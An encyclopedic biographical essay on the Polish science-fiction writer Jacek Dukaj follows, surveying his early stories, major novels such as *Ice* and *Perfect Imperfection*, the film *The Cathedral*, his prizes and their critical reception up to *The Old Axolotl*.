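# Jacek Dukaj: Polish science-fiction writer and essayist

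## First stories, first books and the film The Cathedral, 1974–2002

Jacek Dukaj, born on 30 July 1974 in Tarnów in southern Poland, is a novelist and essayist and one of the best-known living writers of Polish science fiction. He has written fiction about machine minds and the successors of humankind since the 1990s, and more recently essays on artificial intelligence. In November 2023 he was on a list of the 23 most influential Poles in AI. It is less odd for a novelist to be on such a list in Poland than elsewhere, because Polish readers already took one science-fiction writer, Stanisław Lem, seriously as a philosopher of technology.

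### Polish science fiction before Dukaj

Lem wrote most of his major books, including *Solaris* and *His Master's Voice*, between 1959 and 1971. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Poland*, no Polish author of the time could compete with him. He treated humans as one of many possible products of the universe, with no special standing, and doubted that they would understand another intelligence if they met one. Anyone who wrote ambitious science fiction in Polish after him had to expect to be compared with him.

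Younger writers entered the field through *Fantastyka*, a monthly launched in October 1982 with a print run of 140,000. It was the first magazine in Poland devoted entirely to fantastic fiction, and it published Polish and foreign work along with reviews and comics. It also ran story contests, and the one it announced in March 1985 introduced Andrzej Sapkowski, later famous for *The Witcher*.

The Janusz A. Zajdel Award is the main prize of Polish science-fiction and fantasy readers, and naEKRANIE.pl's *Nominacje do nagród im. Janusza A. Zajdla* ranks it as the most important literary distinction in the field. Fans founded it as the Sfinks in 1984 at Polcon, the national convention, and renamed it the following year after Zajdel, a novelist who had died a month before the 1985 convention. According to the book database Inventaire, fans at Polcon choose from up to five nominees in each of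 two categories, novel and short story, and may also vote for "no award". They vote on work from the previous year, so biographies differ by a year in how they date the prize. Counted by year of publication, Dukaj's six awards are for 2000, 2001, 2003, 2004, 2007 and 2010.

Three terms recur in writing about Dukaj. Alternate history is fiction set in a world where some past event turned out differently. The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine or enhanced intelligence changes the world faster than unaided humans can follow. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made from a human mind, that no longer has human physical or mental limits.

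### A debut at sixteen, and the Church in space

Dukaj went to High School No. 3 in Tarnów and then studied philosophy at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. It is unclear whether he took a degree, because the biography on his website and the British Council's *Jacek Dukaj* both use only the word "studied".

The first science fiction Dukaj read was Lem's *The Investigation*, and it prompted him to start writing, according to Visegrad Literature's *The page of Dukaj, Jacek, English biography*. The book is closer to a detective novel than to science fiction. Corpses move, and the inspector never establishes who or what moves them. In 1990 *Fantastyka* published Dukaj's first story, "Złota Galera" (The Golden Galley). Biographies give his age as 16, which is right only if the issue came out after his birthday at the end of July.

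Dukaj's first story, "Złota Galera", is about religion. The literary scholar Pięta, in *Bóg, człowiek, świat w prozie Jacka Dukaja*, groups it with the stories in which Dukaj treats religion as an instrument for manipulating a society and its culture. Pięta argues that these stories target the institution and not faith itself, even when the characters who raise the doubts are atheists. Kozak (2019), in *O mesjaszu i sarmatach, czyli Polska przyszłości w opowiadaniu Jacka Dukaja Crux*, cites a Polish dictionary of popular literature that credits "Złota Galera" with helping to form a current of Polish science fiction about faith. The writer Tomasz Kołodziejczak jokingly named this current "klerykal fiction", from the Polish word for clerical. Wiesiek Powaga's English translation of the story appeared in *The Dedalus Book of Polish Fantasy* in 1996.

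Dukaj collected eight of his early stories in *W kraju niewiernych* (In the Land of the Unbelievers, 2000). In "Medjugorje", named after a Bosnian site of reported visions, God speaks to an armed mercenary who remembers nothing of it afterwards. The narrator wonders whether anyone had imagined a second coming as a computer program. "Ziemia Chrystusa" (Christ's Earth) is about an attempt to conquer a parallel world where Christ founded the Kingdom of God on Earth instead of dying on the cross.

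"In partibus infidelium" (1997) shows more about Dukaj's relation to Lem than any of his other stories. It answers a comic tale by Lem, the twenty-second voyage of the space traveller Ijon Tichy, in which a Dominican friar describes the troubles of converting other planets. Lem's tale consistently mocks religious doctrine, which believers take literally until it destroys them. One gentle species hears its missionary praise the martyrs and kills him as they were killed, to get him into heaven, knowing that it gives up its own salvation. Another embraces chastity so zealously that it faces extinction. The missionaries whom Rome sends to the planets of clever materialists come home as atheists.

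Dukaj starts from the same premise and develops it in three scenes, which the literary scholar Gorliński-Kucik follows closely in *Podróż dwudziesta druga do kraju niewiernych*. In the first, the Vatican has taken six years to decide that the natives of one planet have souls, while Jehovah's Witnesses and Muslims are already at work there. In the second, generations later, 98 per cent of Catholics are not human, and an alien cardinal is travelling to Rome in a sealed chamber at 65 degrees Celsius to help elect a pope, and might become one. In the third, humanity meets the Ghosts, bodiless beings in whom mind and technology have merged over billions of years. The Ghosts have converted and can carry the gospel to species that human missionaries would never reach, but the Vatican tries to stop them because it would lose control of the message.

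The bishop who negotiates for Rome also faces the problem that if a Ghost counts as a neighbour in the Christian sense, so must the most advanced computers, which Dukaj calls supra-Turing, and the line between the living and the dead disappears. Gorliński-Kucik points out that the roles have now switched, with the bishop in the position the sceptics held in earlier scenes and the Ghost speaking of a duty to spread the truth. Lem used aliens to show that religion is irrational, whereas Dukaj's most advanced civilisation is religious, and its technology makes the mission possible.

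This bears on Dukaj's frequent label, "successor of Stanisław Lem". The British Council's profile and the biography on his own website say he is "widely considered" one in the same sentence, word for word, so they count as a single piece of evidence, and a promotional one. Better support comes from Gorliński-Kucik's monograph *TechGnosis, Uchronia, Science Fiction. The Prose of Jacek Dukaj*. Gorliński-Kucik devotes a chapter to polemics with Lem in three of the stories, and considers whether the pair fit the critic Harold Bloom's "anxiety of influence", the idea that strong writers struggle against a dominant predecessor. Succession in that sense means arguing with Lem about Lem's own subjects, as Dukaj certainly does in the 1997 story.

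### Xavras Wyżryn

Under communism, Polish writers used science fiction to say indirectly what the censor would not let them say about their country. After 1989 they could write about Poland openly, and Dukaj did so through alternate history in his first book, *Xavras Wyżryn* (1997). In the novel, Poland loses its war with the Bolsheviks in 1920, which it won in reality, and becomes a Soviet republic where speaking Polish is a capital offence. The Soviets push into western Europe from 1935 until 1944, when the Allies drop atomic bombs on Leningrad, Kyiv and Warsaw. By 1996, when the action starts, the land between Prussia and the Dnieper is a lawless war zone.

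Ian Smith, a young American reporter of Polish descent, travels there to film Colonel Xavras Wyżryn, commander of the Polish guerrillas. Wyżryn's men have captured a Soviet atomic bomb and are taking it to Moscow. He inspires devotion, and he will kill women, children and his own soldiers for the cause. A US network has offered him $250 million for exclusive footage, which he censors before it is broadcast. Przytuła, in *Citizens of the Universe*, dwells on a scene where a guerrilla lifts his sweater to show a T-shirt from the Hollywood film about his commander, with a handsome actor carrying a sabre and a grenade launcher. Przytuła reads the novel as being about how popular culture appropriates historical figures, and as an example of it.

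Critics disagreed about its politics. Paweł Dunin-Wąsowicz took the book as proof that the younger science-fiction writers had national and conservative leanings. Wojciech Orliński, writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought it closer to an anti-patriotic work, since it presents patriotism as a force that can destroy whatever the intentions behind it. He allowed that Dukaj could equally be the last heir of Polish Romanticism, the nineteenth-century tradition of heroic sacrifice for a nation without a state. Przytuła thinks it risky to deduce Dukaj's politics from the book, and the text supports that caution. Dukaj tells the story through an outsider who considers Wyżryn's methods no better than the Soviet ones, and he adds no verdict of his own. One model for the guerrillas was the Chechens' war against the Russian army in the mid-1990s, in which both sides committed atrocities.

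In 1997, Jacek Dukaj published a book containing two short novels, *Xavras Wyżryn* and *Zanim noc* (Before the Night). His website also dates *Xavras Wyżryn and Other National Fictions* to 1997, but that collection, which contains the title novel and three further stories, came out in 2004.

### Black Oceans

*Czarne oceany* (Black Oceans, 2001) is set in the United States of about 2060. The rich have their bodies and their children genetically designed. Brain implants connect people to computers, and many see the world through a digital overlay. Artificial intelligences run the economy and fight each other inside models of the market that no human can follow, so nations compete mainly through the financial exchanges. Dukaj also extends the American habit of suing, so that members of the elite can end up in court over a gesture or a facial expression. Many accept having everything they do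 recorded as protection against false accusations. Only the poor, whose bodies are unaltered, are free of this.

Nicholas Hunt, a politician and lobbyist whom Dukaj has described as "a cynical, egoistic bureaucrat", loses a power struggle and receives a minor secret research project as a kind of exile. The project deals with telepathy and with memes, ideas or habits that spread from mind to mind by copying. The scientists come to consider whether some forms of life could use memes as ordinary organisms use genes. An invader of that kind would need no spaceships, since it would arrive as a change in fashion or behaviour. Then millions of people around the world go insane, and nobody can enter crowded areas. Hunt cannot tell whether he is watching an alien invasion, an experiment gone wrong, a step in human evolution or the technological singularity.

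The last possibility explains why the novel matters for Dukaj's later work. Most fiction about the singularity describes it from outside or after the fact. Hunt is in the middle of it with an ordinary official's understanding, and he would have no way to identify it, because a singularity is defined partly by unaided humans being unable to keep up.

Critics have compared the book with *His Master's Voice*, Lem's 1968 novel in which scientists on a secret American project try and fail to decode what may be a message from the stars. They base the comparison on science and power, and here it is fair, since both books deal with who pays for research, who keeps it secret, and what the generals hope to get out of it. But Lem's narrator is a mathematician recording a failure of knowledge, whereas Hunt is concerned first with his own position, and the thing he fails to understand does enormous harm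 while he manoeuvres.

The novel had a cult following years before it came out. Its publisher, SuperNowa, asked for cuts, and the manuscript shrank from more than a thousand pages to 494. Dukaj later put several of the missing chapters on his website for free. In an October 2001 review in the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza*, Orliński praised the novel's vivid and realistic future but criticized its convoluted plot and its dialogue, which served mainly to deliver information. Readers gave it the Zajdel Award for best novel of 2001.

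### The Cathedral as story and film

A year earlier the same readers had given the short-story award to "Katedra" (The Cathedral), from the 2000 collection. After an accident, a space tug takes shelter on a planetoid. There isn't enough oxygen for everyone aboard, and crewman Izmir Predú dies so that the others can live. Pilgrims begin to visit his grave. One of them, convinced of a miraculous cure, pays for a church over it made of crystogen (in Polish *żywokryst*, roughly "living crystal"), a material that combines nanotechnology, organic biology and evolutionary algorithms. The church grows from planted crystogen. Father Pierre Lavone arrives to examine the claims of sainthood before the planetoids drift permanently into interstellar space.

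Lavone narrates the story irreverently. As Pięta retells it, Predú faced a long and painful death with almost no hope of rescue when he left the ship and unsealed his suit, and his sainthood is largely wishful thinking on Earth. Lavone then finds that he cannot leave, apparently because the cathedral is preventing it. With nothing else to do, he studies the building and finds that his measurements do not match the limits its designers set. Crystogen of the same structure starts to grow in his body and changes how he behaves and thinks.

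Pięta traces the change through Lavone's descriptions of the cathedral. At first its size and its likeness to a lopsided skeleton frighten him. Later he calls it beautiful, though not pretty or soothing. By the end he sees it as a *someone* and wants to join it. Pięta interprets this as a human self in search of a "you" to complete it, and leaves open whether the Absolute that Lavone meets is real or imagined. But the cathedral is also rebuilding his brain, so his growing love for it may be a symptom, and Dukaj includes no other witness to its beauty who could settle the question. Lavone becomes an early example of the posthuman in Dukaj's work.

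Tomasz Bagiński, born in 1976, was a self-taught artist who had studied architecture in Warsaw. His first short film, *Rain*, got him a job at Platige Image, a Warsaw animation studio, where he worked on *The Cathedral* from 1999 to 2002. If the 1999 date is right, he began before Dukaj's story was published, so he either knew the text early or brought it to a project already under way. The Polish Book Institute's *Polish literature* describes the film as "based on motifs" from the story, which is a better description than "adaptation", although the credits name Dukaj as the writer.

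The computer-animated film lasts six and a half minutes and has no dialogue. A lone traveller with a torch walks through a vast church of tree-like pillars during an eclipse. His light falls on living human faces embedded in the pillars, and some open their eyes as he passes. He reaches the unfinished end of the nave and waits. When the sun returns, branches burst out of his body and harden, and he becomes the next pillar.

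Bagiński kept the living building and the visitor it absorbs. He cut Predú, the pilgrims, the Vatican's inquiry and Lavone's voice, which gave the story its irony and slow persuasion. The story's sceptic comes to want the change over a long period of study, whereas the film's traveller is changed within seconds, and only his calm hints that he may have come for it. The faces show him to be one of a series of such visitors, which makes the film frightening even to viewers who know nothing about crystogen.

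SIGGRAPH, the leading conference on computer graphics, named *The Cathedral* the best animated short of 2002, and the film was nominated for the Academy Award for Best Animated Short Film. Some accounts date the nomination to 2002 and others, including Visegrad Literature, to 2003. Both mean the 75th Academy Awards, held in spring 2003 for films of 2002. The film still served as a sample of Polish talent in May 2011, when Prime Minister Donald Tusk gave President Barack Obama an iPad with the film loaded on it.

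Bagiński also made cover art for Dukaj's books, starting with *Czarne oceany* and continuing with the Polish editions of *Extensa* (2002), *Inne pieśni* (Other Songs, 2003), *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość* (Perfect Imperfection, 2004) and the thousand-page *Lód* (Ice, 2007). Bogusław Polch, who drew *Fantastyka*'s space-opera comic *Funky Koval*, had illustrated the cover of the first edition of *Xavras Wyżryn*.

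## The major novels and their prizes, 2002–2013

In 2002 Dukaj left SuperNowa, which specialised in science fiction, for Wydawnictwo Literackie, a general literary publisher in Kraków. The critic Krzysztof Uniłowski noted that some mainstream reviewers looked down on his first book there because it was science fiction, while some fans saw the change of publisher as a betrayal. Over the next eight years Dukaj wrote the books on which his reputation mainly rests. In most of them he changes one basic rule of the world and works out the consequences, which often extend to the grammar of the sentences.

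### Extensa

In *Extensa* (2002), a 164-page novel, most of humanity has turned into something else. Unaugmented people survive only in the Green Country, a farming enclave on Earth where the nameless narrator grows up. He wants to know what lies outside but fears he would lose whatever makes him human if he joined it. Dukaj bases part of the book's technology on the EPR paradox, a 1935 thought experiment about particles whose properties stay linked at any distance. The title recalls *res extensa*, Descartes's term for matter, which takes up space and which he distinguished from the thinking mind.

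The novel opens almost as magic realism, and Orliński recommended it to readers who normally avoid science fiction, since for long stretches it is "a story of a farmer's family". Some early reviewers mistook the posthumans for aliens, which is understandable because the narrator shares little with them except ancestors. Dukaj named cultural conflict as the main theme. The conflict is very unequal, because the Green Country exists only as long as its neighbours leave it alone. Beatrycze Nowicka, rereading the book in 2017, found its hero "irritatingly passive", although he has little power to act beyond the one decision about himself.

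### Other Songs

*Inne pieśni* (Other Songs, 2003) is set in a world where Aristotle was right about nature. All matter consists of five elements rather than atoms. A thing is what it is because a Form (*morphe*) has organised its matter (*hyle*), and illness is a weakening of Form. The Sun and planets circle the Earth through aether. Species do not evolve, because nature has purposes and each creature fulfils its own.

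Dukaj then adds a rule that Aristotle did not have: human will can change Forms. Everyone has an *anthos*, a field of influence, and a stronger Form reshapes a weaker one. The strongest people, each called a *kratistos* or *kratista*, impress themselves on entire countries, including the language, laws, plants and animals. People near a despot become a little harsher, while those near a hedonist become a little better-looking. A traveller who stays long enough in a foreign *kratistos*'s land starts to speak, look and think like its ruler. Talents work the same way, so an accidental punch can be devastating near an *ares*, a born warrior.

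Politics in this world is therefore a branch of physics, and defeat is a physical injury. Hieronim Berbelek was once a *strategos*, a commander whom people obeyed because of his Form. A *kratistos* known as the Warlock broke him, and he is now a sad, minor merchant whom almost anyone can push around. His journey to Africa and eventually to a colony on the Moon gives him a chance to recover his Form.

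The Polish Book Institute describes the novel as a thought experiment on how the world would look if the Greek philosophers had been right. This explains the novel's physics, but its social world owes at least as much to Witold Gombrowicz, whose 1937 novel *Ferdydurke* is about people forcing one another into "form", meaning roles and manners. Dukaj takes this metaphor literally. The classicist Aleksandra Klęczar compared the book's originality with that of Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, though she thought it closer to fantasy than to science fiction. It has the props of fantasy, but it belongs with Dukaj's science fiction because it alters one law and follows the consequences consistently.

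### Perfect Imperfection and its grammar

Dukaj said he set out to write "a space opera to end all space operas" with *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość* (Perfect Imperfection, 2004). In the novel, Adam Zamoyski, a twenty-first-century astronaut, wakes up in the twenty-ninth century. An implant filters what he perceives to spare him the shock, and when it breaks he finds that people like him are relics. The era's powers want a secret he supposedly learned before his ship was destroyed, but he cannot remember it.

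The society is based on a theory by a fictional scientist, Remy, who drew a curve plotting intelligence against adaptation, meaning the ability to use the resources of the universe. Animals are at the bottom, followed by *stahs* (from Standard Homo Sapiens) and then *phoebes* (from Post-Human Being), who can change their bodies and minds and split into many copies with separate tasks. Phoebes are still limited by physics, because the physical constants of any universe limit how good a computer can be. The next step is an *inclusion*, a mind run inside a pocket universe made with better constants. Among all possible universes there should be a best one, the Ultimate Inclusion.

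If every civilisation is developing towards the same end point, old civilisations should grow more alike, wherever they began. They find meeting aliens about as surprising as a new youth fashion. This is nearly the reverse of Lem's view that two intelligences might never understand each other. The convergence depends on a single set of constants being best. If different sets suited different purposes, civilisations could keep diverging forever.

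The higher ranks do not enslave the lower ones, because scarcity has ended and nobody needs what the stahs have. Stahs may stay as they are or move up when they like. But Atłas-Leśniewicz (2015), in *Przez maszynę do Boga*, traces how the novel's changes in education, family life and biology leave an unimproved human far behind the artificial intelligences. Zamoyski has rights and comfort in this world but cannot understand the decisions made there. Orliński was amused that politicians remain incompetent at every level of evolution.

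Phoebes generally have no sex or gender, which is a problem in Polish because past-tense verbs show the subject's gender. "You wanted" is *chciałeś* to a man and *chciałaś* to a woman. Zamoyski says *chciałuś* to a phoebe. Dukaj usually replaced the *a* in the feminine form with *u*. He also added a pronoun, *onu*, alongside *on* (he) and *ona* (she), and gave it its own case forms. The literary scholar Ewa Kujawa found the system coherent, with few exceptions, and thought it fits a gap in Polish inflection. Kruglik (2021), in *Językowe eksperymenty Jacka Dukaja i ich odzwierciedlenie w przekładzie*, cites the view that Dukaj, like Lem, creates a new language and grammar to convey something of a new world.

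The gender-neutral forms, now known as *dukaizmy* (dukaisms), are also used outside the novel. Some non-binary people in Poland use them to refer to themselves. Translators have used them for Bloodhound in the video game *Apex Legends* and in the Polish edition of Maia Kobabe's comic *Gender Queer*. In the Polish version of Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, the narrator, a genderless construct of human and machine parts, speaks in the old neuter, while dukaisms are used for a non-binary character. It is unclear whether dukaisms will last, since other gender-neutral forms compete with them.

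Dukaj wrote most of the novel between 1998 and 2000, before *Extensa* and *Inne pieśni*. That explains why Dunin-Wąsowicz saw it as a step back in a 2004 review. According to its subtitle, the novel is the first third of a trilogy, but Dukaj has never published the other two parts.

### Ice

*Lód* (Ice, 2007) began as a story for a planned collection and grew to 1,054 pages. Its history separates from ours on 30 June 1908, when an object from space exploded over the Tunguska river in Siberia and flattened a huge area of forest. In the novel, the explosion leaves behind the Ice, a form of matter that spreads outwards until it reaches Warsaw. The Lute, "angels of frost" that appear to be the Ice's native inhabitants, drift through the frozen cities.

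In the novel, the First World War never happens, which affects Poland more than the weather does. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country among themselves in the eighteenth century. In reality, Poland regained independence in 1918 because the war brought down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires. In the novel, Warsaw is still a Russian provincial city in 1924.

The novel opens in a poor man's bedroom. On 14 July 1924 two officials of the tsar's Ministry of Winter wake Benedykt Gierosławski, who is sleeping under an eiderdown, three blankets and an overcoat. The window is thick with frost. He owns three roubles and 42 kopecks, hardly enough for a symbolic bribe, and the officials take him away by sleigh. Dukaj writes in the Polish of the period, with many Russian words and spellings such as *Ministerjum* that a reform abolished in 1936. In the first sentence, Gierosławski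 says that only that evening did he "begin to suspect" that he "did not exist", in Stanley Bill's translation for the European Union Prize for Literature.

Benedykt Gierosławski, the protagonist of *Ice*, is a mathematician and a compulsive gambler. The Ministry of Winter offers him thousands of roubles, enough to clear his debts, to take the Trans-Siberian Express to Irkutsk and find his father, who is said to be able to talk to the Lute. Most of the people he meets on the way want to use him, stop him or kill him.

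The characters' "black physics" is the science of how the Ice changes matter. Its most valuable product is *zimnazo*, "cold iron", ordinary iron to which the Ice has given extraordinary properties. Mining and processing it have created a new industry and enormous fortunes in Siberia, so a large faction of the rich needs the cold to continue.

The Ice also changes logic. According to the synopsis in the European Union Prize for Literature's *Winning Authors* (2023), the many-valued logic of "Summer" gives way to the two-valued logic of "Winter", in which every statement is either true or false. Gierosławski is well placed to notice the change because he has worked on many-valued logic with Alfred Tarski, a real logician who was then a young man in Warsaw.

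Many-valued logic was a real Warsaw speciality. In 1920 Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a third truth value for statements about a future that is still open. If 1 stands for true, 0 for false and ½ for undecided, the negation of a statement with value *x* has the value 1 − *x*, and "A or B" takes the larger of the two values. So if "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" has the value ½, its negation does too, and so does "there will or there won't be a sea battle tomorrow", which is always true in ordinary logic.

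Dukaj extends this to the past. Gorliński-Kucik (2015) opens *Pamięć przeszłości versus Historia. O Lodzie Jacka Dukaja* with two lines from the novel: that people who write about the past are making up a fantasy just as much as those who write about the future, and that a memory is true only as long as it does not contradict the present. Łukasiewicz had similarly suggested in a 1922 lecture that past events whose effects have completely died out should count only as possible. On this view, only the present is definite in Summer, and several different pasts could have led to it. Gorliński-Kucik concludes that *Ice* is about the narrative character of all history as well as about a different history.

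Under the Ice, statements about the past are simply true or false, and the future becomes fixed too. The old regimes stay in place, and people become more set in their thinking. Dukaj links logic to politics through the old argument for fatalism, which says that if it is already true that there will be no revolution, nobody can start one. In the novel this argument holds wherever it is cold enough, although ordinary two-valued logic does not by itself prevent revolutions. Łukasiewicz introduced his third truth value partly to escape the fatalist argument. Many philosophers reply that he did not need to, since a statement about tomorrow can be true because of what people will freely do.

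The *liedniacy*, conservatives and Siberian industrialists, therefore want Russia to stay frozen. Their opponents, the *ottiepielnicy*, are mostly revolutionaries who want both a literal and a political thaw. The tsar also wants a thaw, although the frost keeps him on his throne. He has hired Nikola Tesla, who is travelling on the train in disguise, to build a machine that can destroy the Ice. Rasputin leads a sect that worships the Ice. Followers of the philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov hope to achieve human immortality. Józef Piłsudski, who in reality led Poland after 1918, commands Polish exiles and Siberian separatists, and may know where Gierosławski's father is. Everyone is interested in Gierosławski because his father, if he really can talk to the Lute, may be able to influence where the frost goes, and so which countries will have any further history.

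The opening sentence also makes sense in these terms. A man in the Summer condition has no definite past and so no definite self. For long stretches Gierosławski leaves out "I" and reports his own actions with impersonal verbs, a Polish construction that is very hard to imitate in English.

Dukaj said that in *Ice* the science in science fiction is the philosophy of history. The label "alternate history" therefore fits the novel less neatly than it fits *Xavras Wyżryn*. Rather than changing the result of one war, as he had in the earlier book, he changes what it means for the past to have a result. The plot also keeps moving, which was not true of all his earlier novels. Orliński, who had complained about the plotting of *Czarne oceany*, called *Ice* an outright thriller and compared it to Robert Ludlum's. Culture.pl stresses the luxury train, the salons of Irkutsk and the love and crime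 plots as much as the metaphysics.

### Wroniec

*Wroniec* (2009) is a dark fairy tale about December 1981, when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on Poland to crush the Solidarity movement. The title, roughly "Crowman", plays on *wrona* (crow) and WRON, the initials of Jaruzelski's military council. The Crowman carries off most of little Adaś's family. The boy searches for them in a city where a machine drains the colour out of people, policemen called Milipants give beatings meant to kill, and the Most Stubborn Electrician, plainly Lech Wałęsa, leads the resistance.

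According to Culture.pl, the critic Grzegorz Jankowicz argued that Polish literature needed linguistically bold books like this one to keep history out of the hands of politicians. This is strange praise, since the Institute of National Remembrance, a state body, supported the book's publication as part of its anniversary programme. But the language is Dukaj's own, a mixture of a small boy's vocabulary and communist officialese, and reviewers mostly welcomed the attempt to tell the story to people who had not lived through it.

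### Król Bólu and "Linia oporu"

Dukaj first planned *Ice* for a collection that came out in 2010 as *Król Bólu* (The King of Pain). In one of its stories, "Oko potwora" (The Monster's Eye), a ship's navigator keeps a heap of rubbish in his cabin that turns into a sculpture when the gravity is off. In *Chaos a upłynnienie o twórczości Jacka Dukaja*, Gorliński-Kucik describes how the crew look for the sculpture's maker, because contemporary art fetches high prices, and find several wrecked ships joined together with corpses on board.

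The most important piece is "Linia oporu" (Line of Resistance), which is more than 200 pages long and effectively a novel. Its characters have health, youth and everything they need, and nothing obliges them to do anything. They call the physical world *gnój*, "dung", and spend most of their time in *duch*, "spirit", a virtual layer where they can change sex or species, found dynasties and build states. When they look at a stranger, they see that person's job, politics, sexual orientation and how the person behaved at a sister's wedding. Local councils have merged with the games, and cabals formed in Atlantis or the Wild West run the districts.

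Paweł Kostrzewa, aged 27, designs meanings of life as his job, building worlds with goals that people will care about. He has created a new kind of longing from cinnamon, a white hair in the wind, a repeated bass note and a boy's breath, but his work doesn't affect him. He is taking his fourth degree course, which he won't finish, just as he didn't finish the first three. When he sits exhausted under a fountain in a shopping centre, he receives a "+20% Comfort Buff" in the narration, as he would in a computer game.

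The title refers to the obstacles that make a goal matter to people. This society has removed them all, so it has to manufacture new ones. Dukaj told the magazine *Kultura Liberalna* that he took the idea from online games, whose designers have long experience of setting people one target after another, and from Wittgenstein's comparison of language to games. He was interested in games whose aims look senseless from outside but are all-important to the players. Kucharczyk (2025), in *Wojna ciała z technologią. Sztuczna inteligencja w twórczości Jacka Dukaja*, adds that a designer cannot share the players' fascination, because he already knows the rules they have to discover. As a designer, Kostrzewa therefore cannot enjoy the benefits of his own trade. He comes to think that an absolutely free person is indistinguishable from an empty one.

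An obvious reply is that people also care about friends, children and parents, who are not obstacles to overcome. Dukaj counters this by making relationships as optional as everything else. On a visit to his parents in the country, Kostrzewa reflects that the family has died, because nobody needs one any longer for support in old age or even to have a child. It is doubtful that abundance would have this effect, since people who can afford to live alone still mostly form families. At the end Kostrzewa runs out into the May sunshine among other people, apparently happy, though Kucharczyk points out that this may be one more simulation.

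Kucharczyk also thinks that the story, which seemed to describe the near future in 2010, now largely describes the present. The instant profiles, divided attention and game rewards are indeed familiar, but most people still have to work, and the abundance that leaves Kostrzewa's life empty remains unfamiliar.

Gorliński-Kucik reads "Linia oporu", *Czarne oceany*, *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość* and three shorter works as a single account of humanity taking over its own evolution, with Lem's *Summa technologiae* as the main source. In this account, the people in "Linia oporu" are at an early stage, where they can have whatever they want but cannot yet redesign their desires.

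### The prizes

Dukaj's main honours up to 2013 came from several quite different kinds of judges. The Zajdel years below are years of publication.

| Year | Prize | Work | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Zajdel Award, short story | "Katedra" | Fans at Polcon |
| 2001 | Zajdel Award, novel | *Czarne oceany* | Fans at Polcon |
| 2003 | Zajdel Award, novel | *Inne pieśni* | Fans at Polcon |
| 2004 | Zajdel Award, novel | *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość* | Fans at Polcon |
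| 2007 | Zajdel Award, novel | *Lód* | Fans at Polcon |
| 2008 | Żuławski Award, main prize | *Lód* | Academic and literary jury |
| 2008 | Kościelski Award | *Lód* | Jury of critics and scholars |
| 2009 | European Union Prize for Literature | *Lód* | Polish national jury |
| 2010 | Zajdel Award | A work from *Król Bólu* | Fans at Polcon |
| 2013 | Gloria Artis, bronze medal | Services to culture | Minister of culture |

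The Żuławski Award, named after an early Polish science-fiction novelist, is also a genre prize, but fans have no vote. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jerzy Żuławski Literary Award*, several dozen critics and scholars draw up a shortlist, and a jury of about a dozen, most of them with doctorates, picks the winner. Active writers and people from publishing cannot serve on the jury. The first winner was *Ice*, which also won the fans' vote.

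The Kościelski Award brought Dukaj more recognition outside science fiction. A foundation in Geneva gives it to Polish writers under 40, and earlier winners include Sławomir Mrożek and Olga Tokarczuk. Dukaj won at 34 for a novel with a lot of science fiction in it, though the jury had no reason to favour the genre.

Dukaj won the European Union Prize for Literature for *Ice* in 2009, the prize's first year. The prize does not choose the best book in Europe. Juries in eleven or twelve countries each pick one of their own authors, which is why the University of Rochester's *European Union Prize for Literature* called it "a bit of an odd prize". The British Council may read too much into the award when it takes it as proof that the merit of Dukaj's work "transcends a narrowly defined genre". Europe Direct Poznań (2011) describes the prize as reserved for "emerging authors", and the prize's own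 conditions are two to four published works of fiction and no discovery yet by foreign publishers. Dukaj had about twice that many books by 2009, so the Polish jury must have read the first condition loosely. He did meet the second, since the Polish Book Institute lists only stories and excerpts in translation before the prize. Between 2012 and 2013, five of his books came out in Hungarian, Italian and Macedonian. The prize probably helped, although *Ice* did not appear in English until 2025.

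The minister of culture, rather than a literary jury, confers the Gloria Artis medal. Dukaj's is bronze, the lowest of its three classes. Some pages date it to 2017, but the more precise date, 11 December 2013, is more likely to be right.

*Ice* was nominated for the Nike, Poland's best-known literary prize, but did not win. The weekly *Polityka* nominated Dukaj for its Passport award three times, for 2004, 2008 and 2009, also without success. One of the critics behind the last nomination wrote that he had become a star without any help from the media. Mainstream juries had evidently stopped ruling out science fiction, at least in his case. The change was smaller for the genre as a whole. Gorliński-Kucik argues in *„Jutro”. SF jako sposób myślenia* (2024) that Polish science fiction has left its "ghetto" but remains peculiarly isolated from the mainstream.

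## From novels to essays on the end of writing, 2013–2019

After *Król Bólu*, Dukaj wrote shorter fiction and more essays. In *Post-literate Poetics*, Gorliński-Kucik (2019) sees new ideas in Dukaj's work from about 2012 about how one person's experience reaches another, and suspects that he turned to essays because he could not fit them into a novel. In the story "Portret nietoty" (Portrait of a Nontetic, 2012), people have a sixth sense, but the heroine was born without the nerves for it. She tries to work out from smells, colours and sounds what everyone else perceives. The words for the sixth sense don't help her, because she has never felt what they refer to. By 2019 Dukaj had come to think that writing is a poor substitute for experience for everyone, and that technology would replace writing.

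### The Old Axolotl and Into the Night

*Starość aksolotla* (The Old Axolotl, 2015) came out only as an e-book, from the Polish online marketplace Allegro. According to GLLI's *Speculative Fiction in Translation* (2021), this was mostly because of its digital extras, which included layers of hypertext and diagrams of robots that readers could 3D-print. In earlier books Dukaj had woven the rules of his worlds into the story. In *The Relocation of Literature*, Gorliński-Kucik (2016) describes how Dukaj now moved them into linked notes, so the plot moves faster and curious readers can still look things up. One note explains that marijuana in near-future Poland is in a quantum superposition of legal and illegal.

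The story itself is linear, unlike a hypertext novel that readers can take in any order. The Kindle edition of Stanley Bill's English translation, the first of Dukaj's books in English, has no links. It still works as a novel, which suggests that the format matters less to the story than Dukaj hoped.

In the novel, a neutron ray from space sweeps round the Earth, starting with Japan, and kills everything organic but leaves machines intact. Grześ (Bartek in the English version), who works in IT for a Warsaw company, copies his mind just in time with InSoul3, a failed gaming gadget for making avatars of players. About 18,000 other people do the same, many of them gamers. Kaliszuk (2016), in *Postapokalipsa i teraźniejszość*, calls this a malicious joke by Dukaj, since the future of humankind now depends on hobbyists who mostly don't know how to maintain servers or satellites. The copies move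 into robots, from heavy mechs to sexbots, and form guilds like those in online games. They fight over spare parts and power, and count time in thousands of days since the end, because they do not age.

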